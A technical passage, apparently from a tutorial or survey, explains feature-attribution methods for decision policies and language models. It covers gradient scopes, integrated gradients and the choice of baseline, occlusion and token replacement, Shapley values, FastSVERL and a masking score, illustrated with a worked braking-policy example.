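This is the largest change in h along u, per unit of length, that a very small change to the token can cause. Differentiating the single number u · h gives the scores for all tokens in one backward pass. Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the output layer's weights for one word, which makes the score the L2 norm of that logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to h alters the whole probability distribution most, as measured by KL divergence.
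- Temperature Scope uses the direction of h itself. A longer h in the same direction makes the distribution sharper, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

Since the KL divergence has a slope of zero at the original input, Fisher Scope uses its curvature, which the output layer's weights O and the probabilities p determine:

M = Oᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) O

The direction u is the leading eigenvector of M. For a policy with two actions, M simplifies to p(1 − p)(o_b − o_c)(o_b − o_c)ᵀ, where p is now the braking probability and o_b and o_c are the rows of O for braking and continuing. Its leading eigenvector points along o_b − o_c, so Fisher Scope ranks tokens exactly as the L2 norm of the gradient of F does. Fisher Scope also drops the factor p(1 − p) that makes probability gradients vanish. With more actions, the method picks the contrast between them automatically, which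 is convenient, but that contrast may not match the analyst's question.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring the drop in the correct word's log-probability. Across six language models and two tasks, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the best existing gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons. Of the other two, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients did better in the other. When a model continued a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the latest one, which is encouraging for applying it to sequences of states. However, the scores are still local, and some early tokens had inflated scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the extra attention the model gives the first positions.

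For continuous actions with a fixed variance σ², the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, divided by σ², measures how quickly the action distribution changes with the input. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) used Jacobians to compare how strongly policies respond to the current state and to a goal, by summing the absolute values of the entries and calculating the goal's share. This share was smaller for policies trained on more distant goals, even when the test goals were equally near. Training these policies to match the Jacobians of a policy trained on near goals improved their performance, which suggests that the Jacobians captured something that matters for behaviour.

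*STAR* (2026) scores image pixels by reducing a robot's action to one number and differentiating it. It averages the actions in a chunk to get a vector a, then differentiates the projection of a onto its own direction, which it holds fixed. This gives the same gradient as the length of a, so the scores show which pixels, if changed, would make the planned movement larger or smaller. If a robot is moving its hand forwards and a cup's position affects only how far the hand moves sideways, the cup scores zero. To find what moves the hand sideways, the analyst needs to differentiate the sideways coordinate.

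## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

The gradient at the actual input misses any feature whose effect has already levelled off. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path that starts at a baseline, a reference input chosen by the analyst, and ends at the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. For feature k of state t, the score is

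IG_(t,k) = (s_(t,k) − s′_(t,k)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′)) / ∂s_(t,k) dα

Here s is the actual sequence of states, s′ is the baseline sequence, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. All features of all states move together along a straight line.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but on the path from a baseline of 0 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the whole change in f.

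### Computing the scores

In practice, a sum replaces the integral:

1. Choose a baseline and compute F for both the baseline and the actual input.
2. Create m inputs at equal intervals along the straight line between them.
3. Compute the gradient of F at each of these inputs.
4. Average the gradients for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's actual value and its baseline value.
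6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(s) − F(s′).

The last step relies on completeness, the property that the exact scores add up to the change in the target score:

Σ IG_(t,k) = F(s) − F(s′)

This follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of F's slope with respect to the feature times the feature's total change. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the full change in F.

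If the total is wrong, the analyst should use more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each interval. With a single step and a zero baseline, this is the same as gradient times input. In the two-state example, that gave a total of 5.824 instead of 5. Five steps give 5.179 and 20 steps give 5.045. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval gives 5.002 with five steps.

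The check can also expose the problem that normalisation causes for token scores in the released Decision Transformer code. Suppose the interpolation runs from a zero vector to a token whose entries have a variance of 1, and the normalisation adds the usual constant of 0.00001 to the variance. At α = 0.05, the normalised token has already reached 99.8% of its final size. With 20 steps, almost the entire change in F happens before the first point where the gradient is computed, so the scores add up to nearly zero. Using the normalised tokens avoids this, as it does for gradient times input, and so does interpolating the state features.

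A correct total does not prove that the individual scores are right, because errors in different features can cancel.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. Besides completeness, they list these properties:

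- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test, as the flat function above shows.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their internal calculations differ.
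- Linearity: if the target is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Because integrated gradients is linear, the scores for a logit difference are the scores for the braking logit minus the scores for the continuing logit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds affine scale invariance: shifting or stretching a feature leaves its score unchanged if the baseline and the model change to match. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour therefore has no effect, and neither does replacing the obstacle feature with "road clear", provided that the analyst recodes the baseline too. Gradient times input gave different scores after the second change because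 its reference stayed at zero.

A theorem from research on cost sharing shows that methods that integrate along a path are the only ones that always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averages over several paths can also satisfy all five properties. Shapley values are one such average, taken over every order in which the features can change one at a time.

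Suppose a policy relies on the lower of two sensor readings, min(x₁, x₂). The baseline is zero for both, and the actual readings are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to the first sensor because its reading is lower all along the path. Shapley values give each sensor 0.5 because raising either reading alone from zero leaves the minimum at zero. The paper calls a preference for one of these answers "somewhat subjective".

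None of these axioms determines the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the assumptions behind attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and recommend reporting the assumptions with the scores.

### Three baselines for the braking policy

Start with a baseline where both features of both states are zero. Along the path, the current state's obstacle feature and both speeds equal α, while the previous obstacle feature stays at 0. The attention weight on the current state is

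w(α) = 3^α / (1 + 3^α)

It rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its average is

∫₀¹ w(α) dα = (ln 4 − ln 2) / ln 3 = ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.631

The slope of F with respect to each speed is twice that state's weight. The current speed therefore scores 2 × 0.631 = 1.262 and the previous speed scores 2 × 0.369 = 0.738. For the current obstacle, the slope is

4w + 4α ln 3 × w(1 − w)

This is the derivative of 4αw, and 4αw goes from 0 to 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the obstacle scores 3. The previous obstacle feature equals its baseline value and scores 0. The total is 5, as completeness requires.

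A second baseline is an open road, with both states at (0, 1). The car has the same speed but there is no obstacle, and F starts at 2. Only the current obstacle feature differs from this baseline, so it receives the whole change of 3. A third baseline has an obstacle in both states, and F starts at 6.

| Baseline for both states | F at baseline | Current x | Current y | Previous x | Previous y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
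| All zero (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.262 | 0 | 0.738 |
| Open road (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle throughout (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Speed loses all its credit with the open-road baseline because the car's speed is the same in the baseline and the actual state. The attributions then explain why the policy favours braking more than it would at the same speed without an obstacle, and speed cannot account for that difference. Speed can receive credit with the zero baseline because the comparison is with a stationary car on an empty road. It would be wrong to report that "speed had no influence", since the policy still uses speed.

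In the last row, the obstacle in front of the car scores zero because the baseline contains it too. The input and the baseline differ only in whether the obstacle was present a moment earlier, and its earlier absence lowers F by 1.

### Baselines for state sequences

*TIMING* (2025) reports that zero is the usual baseline for time series, but what zero means depends on how the policy encodes its inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, so it does not mean "no information". If a patient's recorded level were zero, integrated gradients would give blood sugar an attribution of zero, even if that reading triggered the model's alarm.

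With normalised features, a zero baseline is the average state, so the analyst is comparing this situation with the average one. That average may never occur. For example, if a robot passes half its obstacles on the left and half on the right, its average position is in the middle of the obstacle.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables. In the original units, the all-zero state is an equilibrium that the system never visits. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave all three variables little importance near the centre of the system's butterfly-shaped path. Plain gradients were largest there, because a tiny change can send the system into the other wing. Similarly, if a driving policy reaches a fork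 in the road with the car's state close to average, its integrated gradients may be small even though a slight change in position would reverse the turn.

The baseline can also replace the whole token with a zero vector, which removes the offset and the time embedding as well as the state. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. State tokens don't necessarily have this property, since an empty road and a crowded one may have vectors of similar length.

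The padding token, which fills empty positions at the start of an episode, seems a natural way to represent a missing state. Using it as the baseline tests how the decision would differ if the episode had started later. But if training masked the padding so that other tokens could not attend to it, the policy was not trained to respond to its vector. Interpolating the vector also leaves the mask unchanged, and the mask itself cannot be interpolated because it is binary.

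A domain expert can choose a neutral state as the baseline, such as an open road at the current speed or a patient with normal readings. For a treatment policy, the scores would account for the difference between this patient's dose and the dose for a patient with normal readings. This is often the clearest comparison, but the policy's output at the neutral state may not itself be neutral. In the two-state example, F is already 2 on the open road, and the scores don't account for that part of the preference for braking.

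A state from another moment works well as a baseline for questions about change. To find out why a robot has just stopped, an analyst can use the previous state as the baseline. In the braking policy, this gives the open-road baseline, because the obstacle has only just appeared. For forecasting models, Higgs and colleagues similarly suggest a reference forecast or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points).

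In a Decision Transformer, the baseline can also be another target return. If the states and past actions stay the same and the target changes from 50 to 100, the return-to-go tokens receive all the attribution for the change in the action. Intermediate targets on the path, such as 75, are ordinary, but their combination with the states may be unusual, for example when a low target appears with states that only a skilled agent would reach. Chen and colleagues found that targets above the best return in the training data could raise performance in the Atari game Seaquest, so a baseline outside the recorded range may sometimes be usable.

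### Looking for a neutral output

Some researchers choose the baseline by the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a target score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly F itself. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) defines its "null input" this way. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can produce a near-zero output too, and the attributions may then highlight that artificial change.

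*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) trained its model to make a neutral prediction on the baseline, a molecule with every feature set to zero. In each batch of 99 training examples, 33 were copies of this molecule labeled 1 and another 33 were copies labeled 0, so the model learned to give it a probability of 0.5. The same method could work for a new policy, but retraining an existing policy would produce a different model from the one that needs explaining.

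*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from the actual input and changes it gradually until the model gives every class nearly the same probability. For a policy with two actions, this would mean moving towards F = 0. The method limits each step and, for images, penalises rough changes. On six image classifiers, it clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. The scores add up to the change in the model's output between the search's endpoint and the actual input, even if the model is not fully undecided at that endpoint. An engineer would still need to inspect the endpoint, because knowing that the policy is undecided there does not show what situation on the road, if any, it represents.

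### States that cannot occur

Even when the baseline and the input are both real states, the states on the path between them may not be. If a feature is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed, the path includes 0.5, a value the feature never takes. A traffic light with separate features for red, amber and green would change from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) through (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half red and half green. Since these features describe one light, the analyst should add their scores.

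Continuous features can also become inconsistent with each other. Suppose a robot arm has a single joint and a length of 1, and its angle changes from 0 to 90 degrees. Halfway, the angle is 45 degrees, but the interpolated fingertip position is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the joint, so the policy receives a state in which the arm is 29% too short.

These impossible states can change the scores without changing anything the policy does in practice. For example, adding the term 6x_c(1 − x_c)y_c to F in the two-state example doesn't change the policy's decisions, because x_c is always 0 or 1 in real states and the term is then zero. Training on real states cannot rule out such a term for the same reason. On the path from the zero baseline, however, the term's slopes average −1 for the current obstacle and +1 for the current speed, so the obstacle's score falls from 3 to 2 and the speed's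 score rises from 1.262 to 2.262. The total remains 5, so the completeness check does not detect the problem.

With the open-road baseline, the obstacle's score stays at 3. When only one feature differs between the baseline and the actual input, completeness determines that feature's score, however the model's output varies along the path. This is a good reason to prefer baselines that differ from the actual input in only a few relevant features.

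Another remedy is to change the path. Ferrando and colleagues mention versions of integrated gradients adapted to discrete text. Martino and Tschiatschek describe a method whose path follows realistic images produced by a second, generative model. Applying this method to a policy would require a good generative model of its states, and errors in that model could affect the scores.

### Averaging over many baselines

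Any fixed baseline hides features that happen to match it. Expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), instead draw baselines from the training data:

EG_(t,k) = E[(s_(t,k) − s′_(t,k)) × ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′)) / ∂s_(t,k)]

The average is over random baselines s′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. The paper used 200 samples for an image classifier. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave black pixels zero attribution, as gradient times input does. Averaging over random baselines removed this problem.

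When scores are averaged over several baselines, completeness means that they add up to F(s) minus the mean of F over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. Suppose half the baselines for the braking policy are open roads and half have an obstacle throughout, all at speed 1. Averaging the last two rows of the earlier table gives 1.5 for the current obstacle and −0.5 for the previous one. Their sum is 1, which equals 5 minus the mean baseline output of 4. If only 1% of the baselines contain obstacles, the scores become 2.97 and −0.01, so the scores depend on the mix of recorded episodes used as baselines.

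Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients need more samples than integrated gradients before the total converges. They also point out that the interpolated inputs still lie outside the training data, so averaging over baselines can still produce inputs like the half-open door. They do not conclude which baseline is best. For a sequence of states, it makes sense to draw baselines from whole stretches of recorded episodes, because drawing each state separately would create jumps between them.

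*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines from the line between an initial baseline and the actual input, which changes the sum of the scores. In the two-state example, F averages 2.35 along the line from the all-zero baseline to the input, so if the baselines are spread evenly along it, the scores add up to 2.65 instead of 5.

### A comparison on a language model

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, compared gradient methods by using their scores to change a language model's behaviour. They used 50 examples from each dataset, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The target score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred answer. For each example, they selected the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative scores, replaced each group with baseline tokens and recorded how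 the model's activations changed. They calculated a vector for each layer from these changes and added it to the activations while the model answered new questions.

The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and three tests covering truthfulness, toxic language and faithfulness to a given text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method for choosing tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
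|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added vector | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random tokens | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Integrated gradients, with only five steps, had the best average, although SmoothGrad was slightly better on FaithEval. Some of the advantage over plain gradients may come from multiplying by the difference from the baseline rather than from the path, because the other two methods, as defined in the paper, do not include this multiplication. Including gradient times input would have separated the two effects. The test also measures how useful the selected tokens are for steering the model, which is only indirect evidence that their scores are correct.

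Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients in the same procedure on vision-language models and reduced the rate of invented image content in LLaVA-1.6-7B from 0.624 to 0.514. They did not compare gradient methods on those models. On navigation policies, Makowski and colleagues used integrated gradients with corrupted embeddings as the baseline. The resulting maps were diffuse and matched human-marked regions less closely than maps from masking did. They suggest that the gradients may shrink over the long path from the action's probability back to the image.

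## Removing or replacing tokens

Occlusion scores a token by removing it and running the policy again. The score of token i is the amount by which the target score falls:

O_i = F(s) − F(s without i)

The score is positive if the token was raising F and negative if it was lowering F. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on a policy that returns only its actions. Unlike a gradient, it measures the effect of a whole change, such as an obstacle disappearing. It requires one extra run per token, or 20 extra runs for 20 past states.

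Before running the policy on "s without i", the analyst has to decide what removing i means. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) points out that perturbation methods in reinforcement learning, which compare a policy's outputs before and after changing its input, depend on predefined rules for making that change.

### Zeroing a state and hiding it

In the two-state example, an analyst can set both features of a state to zero. The analyst can instead hide that state's token from attention, so that the softmax covers only the other state.

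| Change | F | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| Previous state zeroed | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Previous state hidden | 6 | −1 |
| Current state zeroed | 1 | 4 |
| Current state hidden | 2 | 3 |

Zeroing and hiding the previous state give opposite results about whether it favours braking. Zeroing leaves its attention weight at a quarter but reduces its value from 2 to 0, so F falls by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Hiding moves its weight to the current state, whose value is 6, so F rises to 6. The results differ because zeroing compares the previous state's value of 2 with 0, which makes it evidence for braking, while hiding compares it with 6, which makes it evidence against braking.

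If a token has weight a and value v, and the remaining tokens have an average value of u, then hiding it in this policy gives the score

O = a(v − u)

The score is negative whenever the token's value is below the average of the others. For the previous state, it is 0.25 × (2 − 6) = −1. Both scores are correct, but zeroing compares the previous state with a stationary car on an empty road, while hiding compares it with having no previous state.

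In a deeper network, hiding a token only from the position that produces the action may not remove its influence, because other tokens can still pass on what they took from it in earlier layers. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the robot policy π0.5. Hiding the instruction tokens while the policy generated its actions lowered its success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Blocking attention between the image and the instruction earlier, while the policy encoded its input, cut success from 96% to 11.5% on one set of tasks. The first result therefore doesn't show that the policy ignores its instructions, because the image tokens may already contain information from them.

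Blocking all attention to the latest state in a Decision Transformer does not remove the state's information, because the policy reads its action from that position and each layer adds its output to the vector already there. The analyst has to replace the token's contents instead.

### What to put in the token's place

The common replacements are:

- **Zeros.** These are easy to apply, but their meaning depends on how the policy encodes its inputs, as with a zero baseline for integrated gradients.
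- **The mean embedding.** This is the average token vector in the training data. It has a typical size but may not match any real state.
- **Blur.** A blurred image region keeps its overall colour and loses its detail. The equivalent for a series of states is smoothing over time, which would weaken a sudden event such as an obstacle appearing.
- **A sample from the data.** The analyst inserts a state from another recorded moment, repeats this many times and averages F.
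- **Hiding the token from attention.** Nothing takes the token's place, and the other tokens share its attention weight.

To compare these in the two-state example, suppose one recorded state in ten contains an obstacle and the speed is always 1. The mean state is then (0.1, 1), which matches no recorded state because an obstacle is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Replacement | Score of previous state | Score of current state |
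|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.5 | 4 |
| Mean state | −0.02 | 2.79 |
| Sampled states | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Hidden from attention | −1 | 3 |

The current state scores highest in every row, but its score ranges from 2.7 to 4. Replacing it with zeros gives the largest score because this removes the speed as well as the obstacle, while replacing it with the mean or the samples keeps the speed at 1.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six replacements for image tokens in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers used each one to remove all the image tokens, then measured the KL divergence between the model's answers and those it gave when it received only the text. Perfect removal would give a divergence of zero.

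| Replacement for the image tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Hidden from attention | 0.37 |
| Mean embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 |
| Tokens of a black image | 2.72 |
| Tokens of a blurred image | 3.14 |
| Tokens of a grey image | 3.27 |

Hiding came closest to real removal, because the model can still draw conclusions from a black or grey picture. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also used each method to calculate how strongly the model relied on text for each of 100 questions. The methods ranked the questions similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between hiding and every other method. This suggests that the choice of method matters little when comparing questions, but it doesn't show that the methods would rank the tokens within one question in the same order.

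### Inputs the policy never saw in training

An input with a missing piece may be unlike anything in the training data. The policy's output can then change because the input is unusual, even if the missing piece was irrelevant. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, which suggests that it was responding to the black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture.

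Jain and colleagues then removed patches from a vision transformer's input by dropping their tokens. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or chose a related one. Training with half the patches missing helped the convolutional network considerably but made little difference to the transformer. The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

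A policy that reads a series of states may tolerate missing tokens less well than an image model. The Decision Transformer trains on unbroken runs of time steps, so hiding a state in the middle leaves a gap that never occurs in training. Hiding the oldest states is safer because the policy learns to predict an action at every position in a run, including early positions with little history.

*VLA-Trace* reports a likely example of this kind of damage. π0.5 normally succeeded 93.5% of the time on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Its success fell to zero when Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and instruction during encoding, but rose to 71.5% when they also hid the text from the action generator. Since removing more information improved the policy, the missing information can't fully explain the fall to zero. The text tokens probably became misleading once they could no longer take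 in the image.

As a control, Shi and colleagues also hid a newline token, which should not matter. This lowered the performance of the robot policy OpenVLA by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 70.5 for hiding the whole prompt. An analyst of a driving policy could similarly hide a parked car far behind the vehicle. If F changes a lot, the other scores are suspect too. Removing a token is most natural when it leaves an ordinary situation, such as a scene with one fewer car for a planner that has one token per vehicle.

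*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A classifier recognised a brain tumour in a scan but predicted "healthy" when irrelevant parts were masked and the tumour was left visible. The paper measures this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked inputs. For a driving policy, this would mean checking whether random masking makes it brake more or less often overall.

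Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected answers on masked inputs match the original answers on intact ones. This fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is global. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing features. On medical images, text and tables, this often did as well as retraining the model. But with two actions and a correction based only on F, the formula can only scale and shift F, so a positive scale factor leaves the ranking of tokens hidden one at a time unchanged. The fitting also treats the original answer as correct even when the mask covers the evidence for it, so the correction may hide some real effects.

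### Shapley values

Occlusion can miss tokens that duplicate each other. If either of two sensors is enough to make a car brake, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. The same can happen with nearly identical past states. Makowski and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted words from the instructions of navigation policies. For one policy, AwareVLN, the planned movement did not change in 48% of the cases. They attribute this to the policy inferring the missing words from context. In another test, they replaced words with antonyms to prevent such inference, but an antonym also adds false information.

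Shapley values deal with duplicates by removing tokens in every possible combination. For a set N of n tokens, the score of token i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(C ∪ {i}) − F(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of tokens that does not include i, and F(C) is the target score when only the tokens in C are present. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the tokens in C come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in F when i is added, taken over every order of adding the tokens one at a time.

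With zero replacement, the two-state example has four combinations.

| States present | F |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Previous only | 1 |
| Current only | 4.5 |
| Both | 5 |

There are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

φ_previous = ½(1 − 0) + ½(5 − 4.5) = 0.75

φ_current = ½(4.5 − 0) + ½(5 − 1) = 4.25

The scores add up to 5, so they satisfy completeness, while the occlusion scores of 0.5 and 4 add up to 4.5. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave nearly the same token totals, 0.738 and 4.262.

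Shapley values can also be computed by hiding tokens, but the analyst then needs a value of F for the case where every token is hidden. In the two-state example, the softmax then has no tokens to normalize over, so the analyst has to choose this value. Setting it to 0 gives the previous state a score of 0.5 and the current state 4.5. Setting it to 2, which is F on an open road, gives −0.5 and 3.5. The sign of the previous state's score thus depends on an arbitrary choice. Larger models avoid this problem if some tokens are never hidden. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, for example, always keep the fixed wording of the prompt.

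The number of combinations doubles with each extra token. Twenty past states have about a million combinations, and 200 separate features have about 10^60. Analysts therefore estimate Shapley values from samples. One method adds the tokens one by one in random orders and averages the change in F that each token causes. Another, KernelSHAP, runs the model on random combinations and finds the scores whose sums best match the results. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used 1,500 combinations per question for their reference scores. They also reduced the number of tokens by treating each block of neighbouring image patches as one token, and trained a second network that predicts the scores 187 times faster.

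### Replacing features independently or given the rest

If removed features take values from the data, the analyst can draw them independently of the features that remain or draw only values that fit with them. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explain that independent draws can create combinations that never occur. They found that earlier studies had applied the software package SHAP to policies without considering this, although all of its approximations assumed independent features. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, raise the same objection and define the conditional version for game-playing policies:

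F(C) = E[ F(S) | S agrees with s on the features in C ]

The average is over the states the policy visits. A feature's score is its share of the difference between the policy's output in the current state and its average output. If a policy always takes the same action, every feature scores zero.

In the two-state example, suppose again that one state in ten contains an obstacle and the speed is always 1. Suppose also that when one of two successive states contains an obstacle, the other does too 80% of the time. When the analyst removes the previous state, independent sampling puts an obstacle there 10% of the time. Conditional sampling does so 80% of the time because the current state contains an obstacle.

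| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| F when only the current state is known | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| F when only the previous state is known | 2.3 | 2.07 |
| F when neither is known | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Shapley value of previous state | −0.12 | −0.59 |
| Shapley value of current state | 2.68 | 3.15 |

The clear road a moment earlier counts more strongly against braking in the conditional version, because a clear road is unusual just before an obstacle. Each pair of scores adds up to 2.56, the difference between 5 and the average of 2.44.

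Conditional sampling avoids impossible states, but it can give credit to features that the policy never uses. Suppose the state lists the car's speed in both metres per second and kilometres per hour, and the policy uses only the first. Either figure determines the other, so conditional sampling gives them equal scores, while independent sampling gives the unused figure a score of zero. Independent sampling is therefore better for finding out whether a policy uses a particular input, provided that the unrealistic combinations it creates do not disrupt the policy. Conditional sampling is better for finding out which information is associated with the action.

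### FastSVERL

Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute because there are too many combinations of features, and each combination needs an average over many states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which trains one network for each of these two problems.

The first network estimates what the policy would do, on average, if it knew only some of the features. In training, it receives a state from the policy's own experience with a random set of features replaced by a value that they never normally take. It then tries to predict the policy's probability for an action a, using the loss

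E | π(s, a) − π̂(s, a | C) |²

Many states look identical once some features are missing, so the network can't get every answer right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the correct answers over those states, which is the conditional average that the Shapley formula needs.

The second network takes a complete state and an action and outputs a score for every feature at once. For random sets C, training pushes the sum of the scores in C towards the change in probability that the first network predicts when those features become known:

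E | π̂(s, a | C) − π̂(s, a | ∅) − Σ φ_i |²

The sum runs over the features in C. The method samples sets in proportion to weights derived from the Shapley formula, which favour very small and very large sets. A correction then divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that the scores add up to the right total.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the results on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the true values. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01 and were larger when the second network learned from the first network's estimates instead of exact values. In a grid environment called Hypercube, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. The largest version of Mastermind had 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10^11 states, and training converged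 after about as many updates as in versions with 24 and 30 features. This shows that the method is computationally feasible at that scale, but the accuracy of its scores there is untested because nobody can calculate the true values for a game that large.

A simpler variant drops the first network. In place of each conditional average, it draws one real state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output for that state. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages.

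All these experiments used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions but consider continuous states harder, because recorded experience covers them only sparsely. This problem especially affects the simpler variant, since there may be no recorded state with exactly the same speed and position as the current one. An analyst would then have to accept near matches or train a model to generate them.

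A Decision Transformer adds another difficulty, because its training records come from other policies. Beechey and Şimşek tested a correction for such data that gives more weight to actions the explained policy would be likely to take. It reduced the error, but fresh data from the explained policy gave better results. The correction also needs the probabilities with which the policy that produced the data chose its actions, which records of human doctors or drivers do not include.

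### The Interventional Significance Score

*Embodied Interpretability* proposes a cheaper removal method for robot policies that use camera images. Its Interventional Significance Score (ISS) hides many regions at once and averages the resulting changes in the action:

1. Draw N random masks on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarge them to the size of the image. Each cell has a value of 1 (keep) with probability p and 0 (hide) otherwise.
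2. Make a blurred copy of each camera image.
3. Run the policy on the original images and store its action, a*.
4. For each mask m_k, combine the two versions so that the image is sharp where the mask is 1 and blurred where it is 0.
5. Run the policy on the combined image to get an action a_k, and calculate δ_k = ‖a_k − a*‖². This squared change stands in for the KL divergence when the policy has one dominant course of action.
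6. Add δ_k to the total of every pixel that the mask hides.
7. Divide the totals by N(1 − p), the number of masks expected to hide each pixel.

The resulting map is

S = Σ δ_k (1 − m_k) / [N(1 − p)]

To save time, the algorithm does this only at regular intervals and linearly interpolates the maps in between. It can therefore miss a brief event, such as a hand passing through the scene.

Each region's score includes the effects of everything else the masks hid at the same time. In the two-state example, suppose F is the action, hidden states are replaced with zeros instead of blurred, and each state is hidden half the time. The squared change in the action is 0 with nothing hidden, 0.25 without the previous state, 16 without the current state and 25 without either. The previous state scores (0.25 + 25) / 2 = 12.6 and the current state scores (16 + 25) / 2 = 20.5. A third token with no influence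 would score 10.3, the average of all four changes. The scores can therefore rank tokens, but a large score does not show that a token matters. Subtracting the average δ_k from every score would make the map easier to read.

The divisor in step 7 adds some noise. If 100 masks each hide 70% of the image, the number that hide a particular cell is typically within about 5 of 70. A cell that happens to be hidden more often gets a higher score, even if it is no more important than its neighbours. Dividing by the actual number of masks that hid the cell would remove most of this noise.

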